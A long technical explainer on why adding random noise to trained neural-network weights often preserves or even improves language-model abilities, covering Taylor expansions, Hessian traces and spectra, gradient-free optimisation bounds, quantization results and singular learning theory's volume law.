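# Why Random Changes to Trained Neural Network Weights Often Leave Abilities Intact

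## Trained weights, random noise and the curse of dimensionality

A large trained neural network usually keeps working after someone adds a small random number to each of its weights. In large language models, a sizeable share of these random changes even raises the score on a given task. This is surprising because these models have billions of weights, and a random step in a space with billions of dimensions should either ruin the network or do nothing.

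Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, documented the survival. They moved three models, with seven or eight billion weights each, in random directions. Test scores for language understanding, arithmetic, programming and safety stayed nearly constant out to some distance and then collapsed. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, documented the gains. They made 500 randomly changed copies of each of several models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in mathematics. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, 64% of the copies matched or beat the original. For the smallest, with half a billion, none did. (The figure counts ties, so the share that strictly improved can only be lower.)

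### Weights, loss and scores

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that series. Together, the weights form a single vector, θ, with d entries. A model with 7 billion weights is therefore a point in a space of 7 billion dimensions, and changing the weights moves it to another point.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it fits as the next one. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text, so higher probabilities for the correct tokens mean a lower loss. Training mostly works by gradient descent. At each step,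 a program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Pretraining is the first and most general round of training, on a very large body of text, and it produces the pretrained weights. Post-training is any later training that adapts the model to tasks or instructions. Researchers use "pretrained" loosely. For example, Gan and Isola took many of their measurements on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and these versions had already been post-trained.

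A task score, unlike the loss, is the share of answers in a test set that a checker marks as right, so each answer counts as 0 or 1. A model can produce its answer by sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but experiments on random weight changes often use greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest logit at every step. The same weights then always give the same answer, so a different score on the same questions comes from the changed weights rather than from random sampling.

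Greedy decoding can also hide a change entirely. Suppose the top token has a logit of 5.0 and the runner-up 4.2 (invented numbers). Noise that shifts each by 0.3 alters the probabilities, and therefore the loss, but the text stays the same. Chen and colleagues found flat regions mainly when they scored finished answers. When they measured likelihood instead, the curves bent smoothly. They doubt that thresholds fully explain the flat regions, because the wording there often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

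### What a random perturbation is

A random perturbation replaces the weights θ with

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a vector of d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the number that each weight receives. Gan and Isola used σ = 0.005 when they measured how common improvements are. At that setting about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.005, and about one in twenty moves by more than 0.01 (own calculation).

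The noise changes every weight at once, so no part of the network stays as it was after training. It contains no information about any task, because drawing it uses no gradients, examples or answers. Task information enters only if someone later scores many perturbed copies and keeps the good ones.

The surprise comes from two expectations, that random changes to trained weights will destroy a network's abilities and that they cannot improve them. These expectations rest on different arguments, and one could easily fail while the other holds, as in a network that kept its abilities under any amount of noise but never improved.

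### Why random moves should destroy

The argument that random changes should destroy a network's abilities starts from the rarity of useful weight settings. Suppose each weight could take only ten values. A network with 3 weights would have 10³ = 1,000 possible settings, and a computer could try them all almost instantly. With 20 weights there would be 10²⁰ settings, which would take about 3,200 years to try at a billion per second. With d weights there would be 10^d, which for a model with 7 billion weights is a number with about 7 billion digits (own calculations). The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for problems like this, which arise because the volume of a space grows so quickly with its number of dimensions.

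Exhaustive search is hopeless, then, and drawing settings at random is no better if only a tiny fraction of them do anything useful, as the evidence suggests. When Gan and Isola ran a random search around untrained weights, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) introduces a way to estimate the chance that weights drawn from a simple distribution would behave like a given trained network. The estimated chance shrinks as training goes on. It is also smaller for networks that overfit, which fit their training examples but do poorly on new ones. The estimates are rough, and the argument for using them is that they at least correlate with the true chance. Still, the trend fits the idea that training finds weights that a random draw would practically never produce.

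Working weight settings could be very rare in the whole space and still sit in large clumps. A perturbation with σ = 0.005 samples only the immediate surroundings of one working setting, so the rarity of working settings overall doesn't imply that the perturbed network will stop working.

The worry has some basis, because ruinous changes do exist close to the trained weights. Chen and colleagues also used optimisation to search for the most damaging direction, keeping the move the same length as a random one. Even a short move in that direction wiped out every ability they tested. The puzzle is why random noise so rarely resembles these changes.

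### Why random moves should not improve

Even if a random change to a network's weights leaves its abilities intact, there is no obvious reason for the change to improve them. The curse of dimensionality argument is that more dimensions mean more ways to go wrong, so finding a good change by chance should take more attempts.

In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, a draft of a book chapter published in 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) tested random guessing, a crude way to search for weights. They used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, checked whether the network classified all 100 training sequences correctly, and repeated this with new weights until a network did.

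Guessing often worked. One memory task with three free parameters took 6 guesses on average, compared with 1,600 trials for several methods in an earlier comparison. It took so few because getting the three signs right was almost enough, and three signs have only eight combinations. Deciding whether a sequence of more than 500 items contained an odd or even number of 1s took about 2,900 guesses with one small network and 250 with another. Guessing worked much less well when the task required precision. Adding noise to the inputs of the odd-or-even task raised the number of guesses from 2,900 to 41,400.

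The three did not recommend random guessing. They wrote that it "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm" and took its success as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. In their view, realistic tasks need either many weights or very precise ones, which makes guessing infeasible, but they allowed an exception for large networks when solutions are "rather dense in weight space". They also noticed that successful guesses tend to land in flat minima, regions where the error is low and small changes to the weights barely affect it. So they had already linked how easy good weights are to find with how well those weights withstand noise.

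Gan and Isola open their paper with the 2001 verdict and argue that the exception now holds for large language models. They make this claim only for weights near pretrained ones, not for weights drawn from scratch. To test it, they measure solution density, the probability that a random perturbation raises a score by at least a stated margin.

### The classical bounds on search without gradients

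The trial-counting argument also has a mathematical form, from the study of how to minimise a function when one can measure its value but not its gradient. Let f be the loss and g its gradient at the current weights. Pick a random direction z whose d entries have mean 0 and variance 1, take a tiny step of size u along it, and form

ĝ = z · [f(θ + uz) − f(θ)] / u

The fraction is approximately the slope along z, and multiplying it by z gives an estimate of the whole gradient. The average of ĝ over many draws is almost exactly g. But the estimate from a single draw has a squared length on average about d times that of g, so nearly all of it is noise. This is because each draw measures only one number, while the gradient has d. Averaging about d draws reduces the noise to the size of the signal.

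In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), Nesterov proved that a search along random Gaussian directions usually needs at most n times as many iterations as a standard gradient method, where n is the number of dimensions. He assumed a convex function, roughly one shaped like a bowl with no separate, shallower dips. The 2017 journal version, written with Spokoiny, gives the same factor. This is an upper bound, so the search may be much faster.

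Lower bounds prove that, in the worst case, searching without gradients takes more iterations as the number of dimensions, d, grows. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied convex functions on a bounded domain, with gradients of bounded average size, where the searcher can measure the loss at two points for each random sample of data. A method that uses gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to get within ε of the minimum. A method that uses two measurements per sample needs on the order of d/ε², and no such method can do better across the whole class of functions. With one measurement per sample, the requirement can rise to d²/ε². For 7 billion weights and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these rates give 100 iterations with gradients and 700 billion with pairs of measurements (own calculation).

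Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied noisy measurements, where the same point gives a slightly different value each time. They assumed that the function's slope changes gradually and that the function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at no less than some minimum rate everywhere. Even for functions this well behaved, the error after T measurements in n dimensions is at least of order √(n/T). The same kind of limit applies when a searcher learns only which of two points is better. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) shows that the error for strongly convex, smooth functions is larger, exactly of order √(n²/T). Much of this difficulty comes from noise. Without it, as Jamieson and colleagues point out, search by function values can match gradient methods up to a factor that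 grows as a low power of the dimension.

*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this classical expectation with the practical success of evolution strategies, a training method that moves the weights along a reward-weighted average of random perturbations. The method can train models with billions of weights using about 30 perturbations per update. One training run in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) had 500 updates of 30 perturbations each on a model with 7 billion weights. That is 15,000 perturbations in total, or roughly one for every half a million weights (own calculation).

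The theorems are sound, so the explanation must lie in their assumptions or in what they are about. The convexity assumption is not the explanation, even though real network losses are not convex. A lower bound for convex functions also holds for any larger class that includes them, so dropping the assumption does not make the worst case easier.

A better explanation may be that the lower bound describes the worst case. Duchi and colleagues prove it for the hardest functions in a class of linear functions whose slope may point in any direction. A particular language model on a particular task gives just one function, which may be an easy one. Liang and colleagues suspect that the reward curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not fully measure the curvature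 of their models.

Greedy decoding on a fixed set of questions removes the measurement noise that Jamieson and colleagues assume, but the score on a small set of questions is still only a noisy estimate of performance on the whole task.

These bounds all concern getting close to the best possible value, a much harder goal than improving on the starting point. On any smooth slope, about half of all sufficiently small random steps lead downhill, whatever the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions shrinks the gain from such a step, because a random direction in a very large space is only weakly aligned with the gradient. It is therefore unsurprising, and consistent with the theorems, that some perturbations help a little. A large improvement would be harder to explain. Gan and Isola counted perturbations that raised accuracy by margins as large as 5%, and found that these also became more common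 as models grew.

### Competence and the open questions

The effect also depends on the model, which none of this explains. Gan and Isola tested RandOpt, their method that samples random perturbations, keeps those that score best on a small set of examples and combines their answers by vote. One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. RandOpt failed with GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights, and gained little at half a billion. Accuracy climbed steeply from about 1.5 billion weights. Size may not be the only factor. For the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gan and Isola changed "small models" in their abstract to "smaller or insufficiently trained models".

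A capable model does not always show the effect either. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports repeating the random search on GSM8K with 18 models. For 12 of them, the search found perturbations that still helped on fresh questions. Further training can also remove the effect. Dailey and colleagues perturbed a model before and during training on a single task. Before training, noise left the average reward roughly unchanged but widened the spread, so some copies scored higher than the original. After 100 updates, the same noise consistently lowered the reward, and later in the run almost every perturbed copy did worse than the model it came from.

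Whether the changed weights produce the gains is also disputed. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the improvements from RandOpt. They then left the weights unchanged, added a fixed random number to each logit instead, and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks.

The remaining questions are why a network's abilities survive a random change to every weight at once, why some scores go up, and why this happens only in models that are already competent.

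## What one random step does to a network's loss

Whether a random change to every weight harms a network depends on the shape of the loss around its trained weights. For a small change, the slope of the loss (given by the gradient g) and its curvature (how quickly the slope changes as the weights move) determine the average damage and the chance that the loss goes down.

### Slope and curvature

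A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there. If L is the loss, then for small steps

L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + σ gᵀε + ½σ² εᵀHε

As before, θ holds the d trained weights, σ is the noise scale and ε is the vector of random numbers. The term gᵀε is the sum of each entry of the gradient g times the matching entry of ε. H is the Hessian, a d × d matrix whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope of the loss for weight i changes as weight j changes. The term εᵀHε is the sum of Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ over all i and j.

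The slope term is σ times a sum of independent normal numbers gᵢεᵢ. Each has mean zero, because εᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, and their variances add up to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. The slope term is therefore normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

The curvature term does not average zero. For two different weights the product εᵢεⱼ averages zero, so every entry off the diagonal of H drops out. For a single weight, εᵢ² averages 1. What remains is the sum of the diagonal entries, or the trace, Tr(H). The average change in the loss is therefore

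½σ² Tr(H)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, derive the same expression and use it to show that a search by random perturbations favours, among equally good solutions, those with a small trace. One of their examples, the loss ½(yᵀz − 1)² for vectors y and z, resembles a tiny two-layer network whose output should be 1. The loss is zero whenever yᵀz = 1, and the trace at such a point is ‖y‖² + ‖z‖². If y and z are the same vector of length 1, the trace is 2. Multiplying y by 10 and dividing z by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises the trace to about 100, so the same noise raises the loss about fifty times as much on average (own calculation).

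The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. If an eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss bends sharply upward along its eigenvector. If it is near zero, the slope barely changes in that direction, and if it is negative, the loss bends downward.

### The length of a step and its direction

In a network with 7 billion weights, a random step with σ = 0.001 moves each weight by about 0.001. But the whole step is about 84 units long, because its length is close to σ√d, where d is the number of weights, and the square root of 7 billion is about 84,000 (own calculation).

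Nearly all random steps have this same length. The squared length of ε is the sum of 7 billion terms εᵢ², each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum averages 7 billion with a standard deviation of only about 118,000, so the relative variation is tiny (own calculation). Dailey and colleagues give the general result that the standard deviation of the step's length approaches σ/√2 as d grows. In the example this is about 0.0007, compared with a length of 84. They compare the perturbations to a soap bubble, because nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around the trained weights. The interior is practically empty, even though zero is the most likely value for each number in ε, because a step lands near the centre only if billions of numbers are unusually small at once.

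The step's component along any one direction chosen in advance is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. This holds even for the direction along which the loss bends most sharply. A step 84 units long therefore typically moves the network only about 0.001 in that direction, with the rest of its length spread across the billions of other directions.

Suppose the curvature along the chosen direction is λ. According to the expansion, a step of 84 units straight along it would add about 3,500λ to the loss. The random step adds ½λσ², or 0.0000005λ on average, which is 7 billion times less (own calculation). The expansion would fail long before 84 units in a sharply curved direction, so the larger figure is not a forecast. But the comparison explains how the ruinous directions that Chen and colleagues found by optimisation can exist right next to the trained weights while random noise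 almost never does comparable harm.

The same reasoning applies to a group of sensitive directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study why training a model on harmless data can weaken its safety behaviour. As a baseline, they analyse a step in a uniformly random direction and prove that about k/d of its squared length lies within any fixed group of k of the d directions. If 1,000 of 7 billion directions mattered for safety, a step of 84 units would move only about 0.03 units within them (own calculation). Springer and colleagues argue that this baseline gives false reassurance about actual fine-tuning, because gradient descent is not random and, in their analysis, the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path into the sensitive directions.

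Their theorem also gives the average increase in loss from a random step of fixed length η as η²/(2d) times the trace of a matrix that stands in for the Hessian. Although this formula divides by d, a large number of dimensions doesn't by itself make noise harmless, because the length of noise with a fixed σ grows with √d. Substituting η = σ√d cancels d and leaves ½σ² times the trace, as before. If every added weight brought as much curvature as the existing ones, doubling the model's size would double the average increase in loss at the same σ. Random noise therefore does little damage only if the average curvature per direction is very small.

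### The chance that a random step lowers the loss

For a perturbation to lower the loss, the slope term has to be negative and large enough to outweigh the curvature term. Suppose that the curvature term stays close to its average for every perturbation. The change in the loss is then

σ‖g‖u + ½σ² Tr(H)

where u is a standard normal number. This is negative when u is below −σTr(H)/(2‖g‖). Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal number is below x, the chance of an improvement is about

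Φ(−σ Tr(H) / (2‖g‖))

The chance that a random step lowers the loss depends only on the ratio σTr(H)/‖g‖. Where the trace is zero but the slope is not, the ratio is 0 and half of all random steps lower the loss. A ratio of 1 gives 31%, a ratio of 2 gives 16% and a ratio of 4 gives 2% (own calculations). Shrinking σ brings the chance back towards 50%, but it also makes each improvement smaller. A typical gain from the slope is about σ‖g‖. In the example with 7 billion weights, a step of the same length straight downhill would, to first order, gain about 84,000 times as much (own calculation).

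The gradient and the Hessian here depend on which loss is measured. Pretraining reduces the slope of the loss on general text, but the loss on arithmetic problems can still have a clear slope at the same weights. A random step can therefore improve a pretrained model's performance on a particular task. Training on that task should reduce the slope and make such improvements less likely, which fits Dailey and colleagues' finding that noise became consistently harmful during such training. Their measurements before training also suggest that the slope mattered more than the curvature. As they raised σ from 0.0001 to 0.002, the spread between perturbed copies grew roughly in proportion to σ, while the average reward stayed nearly constant. A dominant curvature term would have changed the average reward by an amount that grew with σ².

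Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation*, prove a version of the formula with explicit error bounds. They assume a loss that is exactly quadratic and curves upward in every direction. Their bounds are tight only when the curvature comes from many directions. One way to count these is the quantity

r = Tr(H)² / Tr(H²)

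where Tr(H²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If k directions share the curvature equally and the rest are flat, r equals k. The bounds on the chance of improvement include an error of 2/(δ²r), where δ is the relative error one allows in the ratio. With δ = 0.1, r must be at least 10,000 to bring this error down to two percentage points (own calculation).

The formula can greatly underestimate the chance of improvement when r is small. In the extreme case, one direction holds all the curvature and the gradient is at right angles to it. Many random steps then move very little in that direction, so curvature adds almost nothing to the loss, while a few steps move far enough for it to add a lot. At a ratio of 4, the chance of improvement is about 21% instead of 2% (own calculation). Negative eigenvalues are another complication, because they can cancel positive ones in the trace and bring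 the average damage near zero even though individual steps meet a great deal of curvature.

Task scores add another source of variation. When Dailey and colleagues moved a model along a random line and measured its accuracy on Sudoku puzzles, much of the variation happened over distances far smaller than the perturbations they used in training. They model this jitter as random noise with standard deviation s, and put the total spread of rewards at

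√(σ²‖g‖² + ½σ⁴Tr(H²) + s²)

The three terms come from the slope, the uneven curvature and the jitter. The simple formula for the chance of improvement keeps only the slope term. Jitter widens the spread without changing the average, so it moves the share of better-scoring copies towards a half. The simple formula also leaves out everything in the loss beyond slope and curvature, and this omission matters more as σ grows. It ignores ties too, which are common when a score counts right answers.

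### What researchers have measured

Evaluating these formulas requires the gradient and eigenvalues of a real model. Researchers usually describe trained networks as having very many eigenvalues near zero, the bulk, and a few much larger ones, the outliers. Liang and colleagues trace this description to papers by Levent Sagun and others in 2017 and Behrooz Ghorbani and others in 2019. In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law, a smooth pattern in which each eigenvalue is proportional to its rank raised to a fixed power.

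The few large outlier eigenvalues have little effect on the loss after a random step unless they are enormous, because the step moves only about σ along each one's eigenvector. But the bulk contains billions of eigenvalues, so it can make up most of the trace even if its average curvature is tiny.

Nobody can write down the Hessian of a language model, since 7 billion weights would give it about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. But a program can find what the Hessian does to a single vector v by computing the gradient at two nearby points:

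Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / 2h

where ∇L is the gradient and h is a small distance. Repeating this ten or twenty times from a random start yields a short list of representative eigenvalues, each with a weight that estimates what share of all directions it stands for.

In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) applied this approach to a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama, using exact derivatives instead of the two nearby points. The estimate assigned nearly all directions a single curvature near zero. The outliers had sizes in the thousands and tens of thousands, but together they accounted for roughly one direction in 10 billion, or about seven in this model (own calculation). The largest positive outlier was about 21,000 on one set of Wikipedia text. A perturbation with σ = 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.01 on average through that outlier (own calculation),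 which a model could easily tolerate.

The value of the bulk is much less certain. The calculation gave 0.0145 on Wikipedia text and 0.0000011 on news text. Over 70 billion directions, these values would add about 1 billion and 79,000 to the trace. At σ = 0.001, the expansion would then predict an average rise in the loss of about 500 and 0.04, respectively (own calculations). The first prediction is absurd, because a model that guessed uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5. Granziol warns that the method reproduces only certain averages of the eigenvalues, and that limited numerical precision makes it impossible to tell whether the bulk is exactly flat or very nearly flat. The distinction hardly matters for compressing a model, but it matters a lot for random noise, because the trace adds up the tiny curvatures of billions of directions. The measurements therefore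 support the view that there are a few sharp directions, but they do not provide a usable trace.

The outliers also depend on the text. They disappeared when Granziol fed random data to a trained model, but appeared with real news text, and larger samples produced more of them. Some of the largest outliers in the 70-billion-weight model were negative, which is odd for a trained network because the loss should fall steeply along such a direction. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights. They suggest the model had not memorised the test text, but call the result only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

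Small text samples may also explain some of the negative eigenvalues. *HessFormer* reports that in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, the negative eigenvalues vanished with larger samples of that data but remained on text from outside it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that cutting the sample from 1% of the training data to 0.01% raised the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative ones. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change when they used thirty times as much training data on a small Pythia model. The estimates may stabilize once the sample is large enough, at least for text like the training data.

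Even a perfect list of eigenvalues would describe the loss only in the immediate surroundings of the trained weights. For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev got clear results when the distance h was between 0.0001 and 0.001. A perturbation with σ = 0.001 moves the weights of a 7-billion-weight model 84 units. Only tests with actual noise can show whether curvature at the starting point still describes the loss that far out.

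Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, tracked curvature during training by finding the smallest step along the training direction that raises the loss. The sharper the curvature along that direction, the shorter the step. They tested saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Curvature fell quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of its 4-trillion-token pretraining and a later stage on 50 billion more tokens.

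Training evidently does not flatten the loss landscape in every direction, but this rise in curvature doesn't imply that random noise became more harmful. Kalra and colleagues show that in the simplest case, plain gradient descent, the curvature along a training step is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. For a random step, all the eigenvalues count equally on average. A few sharp directions that line up with the gradient can therefore dominate the curvature along a training step but barely affect the average curvature along a random one.

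### A single layer

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Within each matrix, too, noise can be large in total but have a small effect in any one direction. For example, noise with σ = 0.005 added to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is itself a matrix with about 16.8 million entries. Its total size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 0.005 × 4,096 = 20.5. But its output is at most about 0.64 times as long as its input, because a standard result in random matrix theory puts the maximum ratio close to σ(√4,096 + √4,096). For a typical input, the ratio is about 0.32 (own calculations).

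The two figures differ so much because the noise has no preferred direction. A matrix stretches inputs by different factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. A matrix of total size 20.5 could have one singular value of 20.5 and the rest zero, so that it stretches inputs along one direction by a factor of 20.5. Random noise instead has its size spread across 4,096 singular values, all between 0 and about 0.64.

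Trained matrices can be much more uneven. Suppose one stretches some inputs by a factor of 10 and others by only 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The noise adds an error of about 0.32 per unit of input, which is about 3% of the useful output for the first group and 64% for the second. So noise does little harm if the inputs the matrix actually receives lie mostly along the directions with large singular values.

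Gradient descent gives a reason to expect this alignment. For a single input, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column of error signals multiplied by that input written as a row. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the matrix only in the input directions present in the training data, and changes it most in those that occur often and matter for the loss. In the random matrix that training starts from, no direction stands out. This argument makes the alignment plausible but doesn't measure it, and the methods that train large models rescale the gradient in ways that blur the pattern. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the trained matrix would have little to align with. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) makes the related point that the size of the rounding error in the weights is enough to determine the error in a layer's output only when the inputs vary equally in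 all directions.

The output error is also spread thinly across many directions. For an input of length 1, the error is about 0.005 in each of the 4,096 output numbers, and about the same along any other single direction in the output. A later part of the network that depends on only a few of these directions therefore receives very little of the error.

A model has dozens of layers, though, and each passes its errors on to the next. If 32 layers each added an independent error of 3%, the total would be about 17%, since independent errors partly cancel. If all the errors pointed the same way, the total would be 96% (own calculations). Later layers could also amplify or shrink the errors they receive.

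Granziol and Juarev compared the full Hessian with a version that left out all entries connecting weights in different layers. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the simplified version had an average error of 94% when they applied both to random vectors. So the effect of changing one layer depends heavily on how the others change.

When the noise in each weight is independent, the interactions between layers cancel on average. They are off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, so they don't contribute to its trace and affect only how much the damage varies between perturbations. To second order, the average damage from perturbing the whole model is therefore the sum of the average damage from perturbing each layer alone.

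Tests of quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights to fewer bits, agree with this. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, studied how rounding raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They prove that for small errors the rise is approximately

Σ αₗtₗ²

where tₗ² is the squared error in layer l relative to the squared size of its weights, and αₗ is a constant for that layer. The constant does not depend on the method of rounding. Their proof assumes that the links between weights are negligible after some rescaling, which is hard to square with the later result from Granziol and Juarev. Independent Gaussian noise does not need this assumption, because the links already average out.

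On Llama 3.1 8B, the sum predicted the measured perplexity well for weights stored with 3 to 8 bits, but not with coarser rounding. Although rounding errors are not Gaussian noise, the result suggests that modest errors in many layers can add up without compounding, and that slope and curvature at the trained weights no longer predict the damage once the errors are too large.

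## How working weights can be rare overall and common nearby

Working weight settings can be extremely rare in the whole weight space and still fill most of a small cloud around one trained point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plausible settings of a model with 7 billion weights fill a ball with a radius of 1,000 units, and that every setting within 100 units of the trained weights works. The working ball has a tenth of the radius, so it fills one part in 10^7,000,000,000 of the volume, and a random draw from the large ball would practically never land in it. But adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each trained weight moves the model only about 84 units, so it practically always stays inside the working ball (own calculations).

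Real working regions are wide in some directions and narrow in others. How large they are, and why, is harder to establish.

### The odds of drawing a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the global share of working weights for Pythia 31M, a model with 31 million weights. They consider weights drawn at random from the distribution that supplies them before training. A draw counts as a match if the average KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the trained model's is at most 0.01, in the same units as the loss. The estimated chance of a match was about one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly twelve zeros per weight (own calculation).

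The number depends on where the trained weights lie as well as on how much they can change without losing the ability. If training moves a weight five standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve it was first drawn from, a new draw from that curve is about 270,000 times less likely to land there than at the centre (own calculation).

To estimate the volume of the region, their program picks a random direction from the trained weights and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions, provided that the straight line from the trained weights to any point in the region stays inside it. The program also counts each point in proportion to how likely a random draw is to land there.

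Plain random sampling of directions badly underestimates this average. With 31 million weights, if the region extends 1% further in one direction than in another, the longer direction counts about 10^134,000 times as much (own calculation). The average therefore depends almost entirely on rare, long directions that a sample of a thousand will miss.

An ellipsoid, or stretched ball, illustrates the error. Suppose half of its axes have a radius of 1 and the other half a radius of 100. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance from the center to the surface to about 1.4. A ball with the same volume would have a radius of 10, so plain sampling underestimates the volume by a factor of about 7 for every dimension (own calculation).

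Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring flatter directions and then correcting for the resulting bias. They find those directions using records from Adam, a common training method that tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient. The result is still effectively a lower bound. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, but there is no similar limit on underestimates. The true odds are probably better than one in 10^360,000,000, by an unknown amount.

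This bias doesn't affect experiments with random perturbations, because a perturbation is a move in a random direction. In the ellipsoid, noise would start to do damage at a distance of about 1.4. Stretching the long axes from 100 to 1,000 would increase the volume enormously but barely change that distance. A large volume therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will tolerate noise.

### Many settings for one function

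Working regions have width partly because many weight settings compute the same function. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) discusses two common symmetries, permutation and rescaling.

Permutation means reordering the hidden units, the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has about 4 × 10^2,567 orderings. A hundred such layers would provide about 10^257,000 copies of a network, which makes almost no difference to odds like one in 10^360,000,000 (own calculations). The copies are also usually far apart, so a small perturbation is unlikely to reach another one.

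Rescaling works on units with a rectifier, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As in the earlier example with the vectors y and z, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. The trained weights can therefore move continuously through equivalent settings, but each unit adds only one direction of this kind. A unit with 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights has 8,192 weights, so this symmetry makes only a tiny share of the directions exactly flat.

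Other directions are flat because the data never use them. Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that several pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results.

A network can also have more weights than constraints. One equation in three unknowns usually leaves a plane of solutions, and m constraints on N weights leave about N − m directions free. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. OLMo-2 7B was pretrained on more than 500 tokens per weight (own calculation). Those tokens share many patterns, so they impose far fewer separate constraints than there are tokens, but nobody knows how many. A test with a few hundred questions imposes far fewer still.

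### The volume law of singular learning theory

Many other directions are nearly flat. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how they add to the volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply his volume law to the surroundings of a single minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at any point nearby. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

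V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2 and m is 1. For more degenerate shapes, λ can be much smaller, so the volume shrinks more slowly as the allowed loss falls.

Two weights, a and b, are enough to show the difference. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (ab)², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the good settings form a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, any b works if a is smaller than √ε in size. For larger a, the size of b must stay below √ε/|a|. Adding up these strips gives an area of

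4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ is ½ and m is 2. The logarithm comes from the region around the centre, where the two arms of the cross meet. The table gives the share of the square that has a loss below ε (own calculations).

| Allowed loss ε | Loss a² + b² | Loss (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The effect of noise depends on the starting point. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the bowl's loss by 0.02 on average. The same noise raises the loss (ab)² by an average of only 0.0001 from the centre of the cross (a = b = 0), where the Hessian is zero. From a = 1, b = 0, where the loss is also zero, the average rise is about 0.01, a hundred times as much (own calculations).

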